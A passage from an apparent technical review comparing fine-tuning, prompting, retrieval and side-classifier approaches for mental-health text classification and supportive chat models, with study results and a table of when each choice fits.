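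One of their test cases resembles a mental-health classifier. After LoRA training to sort commands into seven types, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% on mathematics problems and 1.8% and 0% on two sets of programming problems. The repair raised these scores to 35.8%, 36.0% and 23.2%. The model had scored 39.3%, 56.1% and 63.8% before tuning.

Across the six models in the main test, repaired models reached 93.4% of the original general score and kept 99.5% of the domain score. Leaving the correction on for every prompt lowered the domain score. However, Tang and colleagues used base models and did not test instruction following. The side network also learned from labelled general examples, which may be why some repaired models beat the originals on several benchmarks.

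### Where fine-tuning still wins

Leaving a model's weights unchanged avoids damaging them, but usually makes its labels less accurate. *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis* (Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis, 2025) compared four approaches, all on Llama 3 8B, in separate tests on Reddit posts about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicide, and on tweets with six emotions.

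| Approach | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 80% | 91% |
| Instruction alone | 68% | 49% |
| Instruction and similar labelled examples from a search | 56% | 47% |
| Instruction and two random examples per label | 45% | 39% |

Fine-tuning performed clearly better, and adding examples to the prompt made results worse. Some of that may be a format problem. A label's recall divided by its precision equals the number of times the model used the label divided by the number of times it occurred. With random examples, this ratio was between 0.54 and 0.75 for all four Reddit labels, so the model must have given many posts an answer outside those four. Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels would avoid that. Kermani and colleagues also used only one simple prompt, and accuracy with retrieval ranged from 31% with poor matches to 64% with good ones.

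Moon, Lee and colleagues (*DepressLLM*, 2025) found a similar advantage on a clinically better measure. They recorded 3,699 people describing happy and distressing memories and predicted who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who scored 10 or more higher than a random person who scored less, so guessing gives 0.5.

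| Approach | AUC |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, prompt only | 0.646 |
| GPT-4.5, prompt only | 0.749 |
| MentalRoBERTa, a small text classifier | 0.748 |
| Text embeddings with a conventional classifier | 0.762 |
| Phi-4 14B, fine-tuned | 0.828 |

The fine-tuned system also used a better method of extracting the answer, which added up the probabilities of every questionnaire score from 10 to 27. This method accounts for only part of the gain. GPT-4.1 reached 0.724 with a prompt, 0.807 with fine-tuning, and 0.835 with both fine-tuning and the new method. A system that only reads probabilities doesn't have to write sentences, so a loss of instruction following wouldn't affect its labels.

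Moon and colleagues also ran MentaLLaMA-chat-13B, which ignored the prompt or gave no clear classification in 303 of 740 cases (41%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 44%). This is much better evidence of unreliability than the one output in the MindGuard test. But they didn't run Llama 2 13B Chat for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from fine-tuning. The recordings came from a South Korean study, and if the transcripts were in Korean, the language could explain many of the failures.

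Prompting works better for yes-or-no questions than for rating severity. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) found that untuned models were good at deciding whether a post showed depression but struggled to rate its severity. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), which covers eight datasets in several languages, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning about emotions generally helped. Small models perform worse without fine-tuning. The best two of the nine that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 45.5% and 47.0% over six tasks, and adding examples to the prompt helped only modestly.

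### A classifier or a search beside an untouched model

For supportive conversation, the case for fine-tuning is much weaker. *PromptSense* (Lee, Zhou and Sun, 2026) left an 8-billion-parameter chat model unchanged and put a separate classifier, built on MentalRoBERTa, in front of it. The classifier estimates the user's mental state and emotions, and the software adds these estimates to the chat model's prompt. Three AI judges gave the plain chat model an average of 8.73 out of 10 and the version with the classifier 8.83 or 8.85, depending on the prompt's wording. Fine-tuning on 2,612 counselling examples gave 8.68. The differences are tiny, and one judge was MentaLLaMA, so the safest conclusion is that this fine-tuning brought no visible benefit.

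The classifier chose the right one of five categories only 68% of the time, and the categories are Reddit forums. One sample prompt describes the user's mental state as "78.45% self.offmychest", which gives a chat model very little information. A developer should translate such labels into plain words and send high-risk results directly to a fixed crisis procedure, as Lee and colleagues propose.

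Retrieving clinical text can supply a current guideline or a description of a coping exercise, but it doesn't teach a model where annotators draw the line between mild and moderate depression. In *coTherapist*, retrieved passages reduced invented facts but sometimes made replies wordy or too formal. Retrieval can also be combined with fine-tuning. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) tunes Gemma 4 E4B on MentalChat16K, then uses a draft reply to decide whether to search a small collection of guidelines. The tuned model still has to follow an instruction to use the passages, so retrieval can't make up for a serious loss of instruction following.

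### Conditions for each choice

| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, unchanged chat model | The product mainly talks to users, or the labels are simple and the model already handles them |
| Examples in the prompt | Labelled data are scarce, and a test shows that the examples help |
| Retrieval | Answers depend on facts or guidelines that change |
| Small classifier beside a chat model | The product needs both labels and conversation, and the classifier is accurate enough |
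| Adapter for one task | The small classifier isn't accurate enough, and the app controls when labelling happens |
| Fine-tuning for every request | The model has one narrow job, such as grading severity, with thousands of labelled examples |
| Interpolation | A model tuned from a chat model has lost instruction following, and the original is available |
| Instruction residual | The developer has a large amount of raw clinical text, and both base and chat versions are public |
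| Second round of tuning | Merging recovers too little, and repeating the original training isn't possible |
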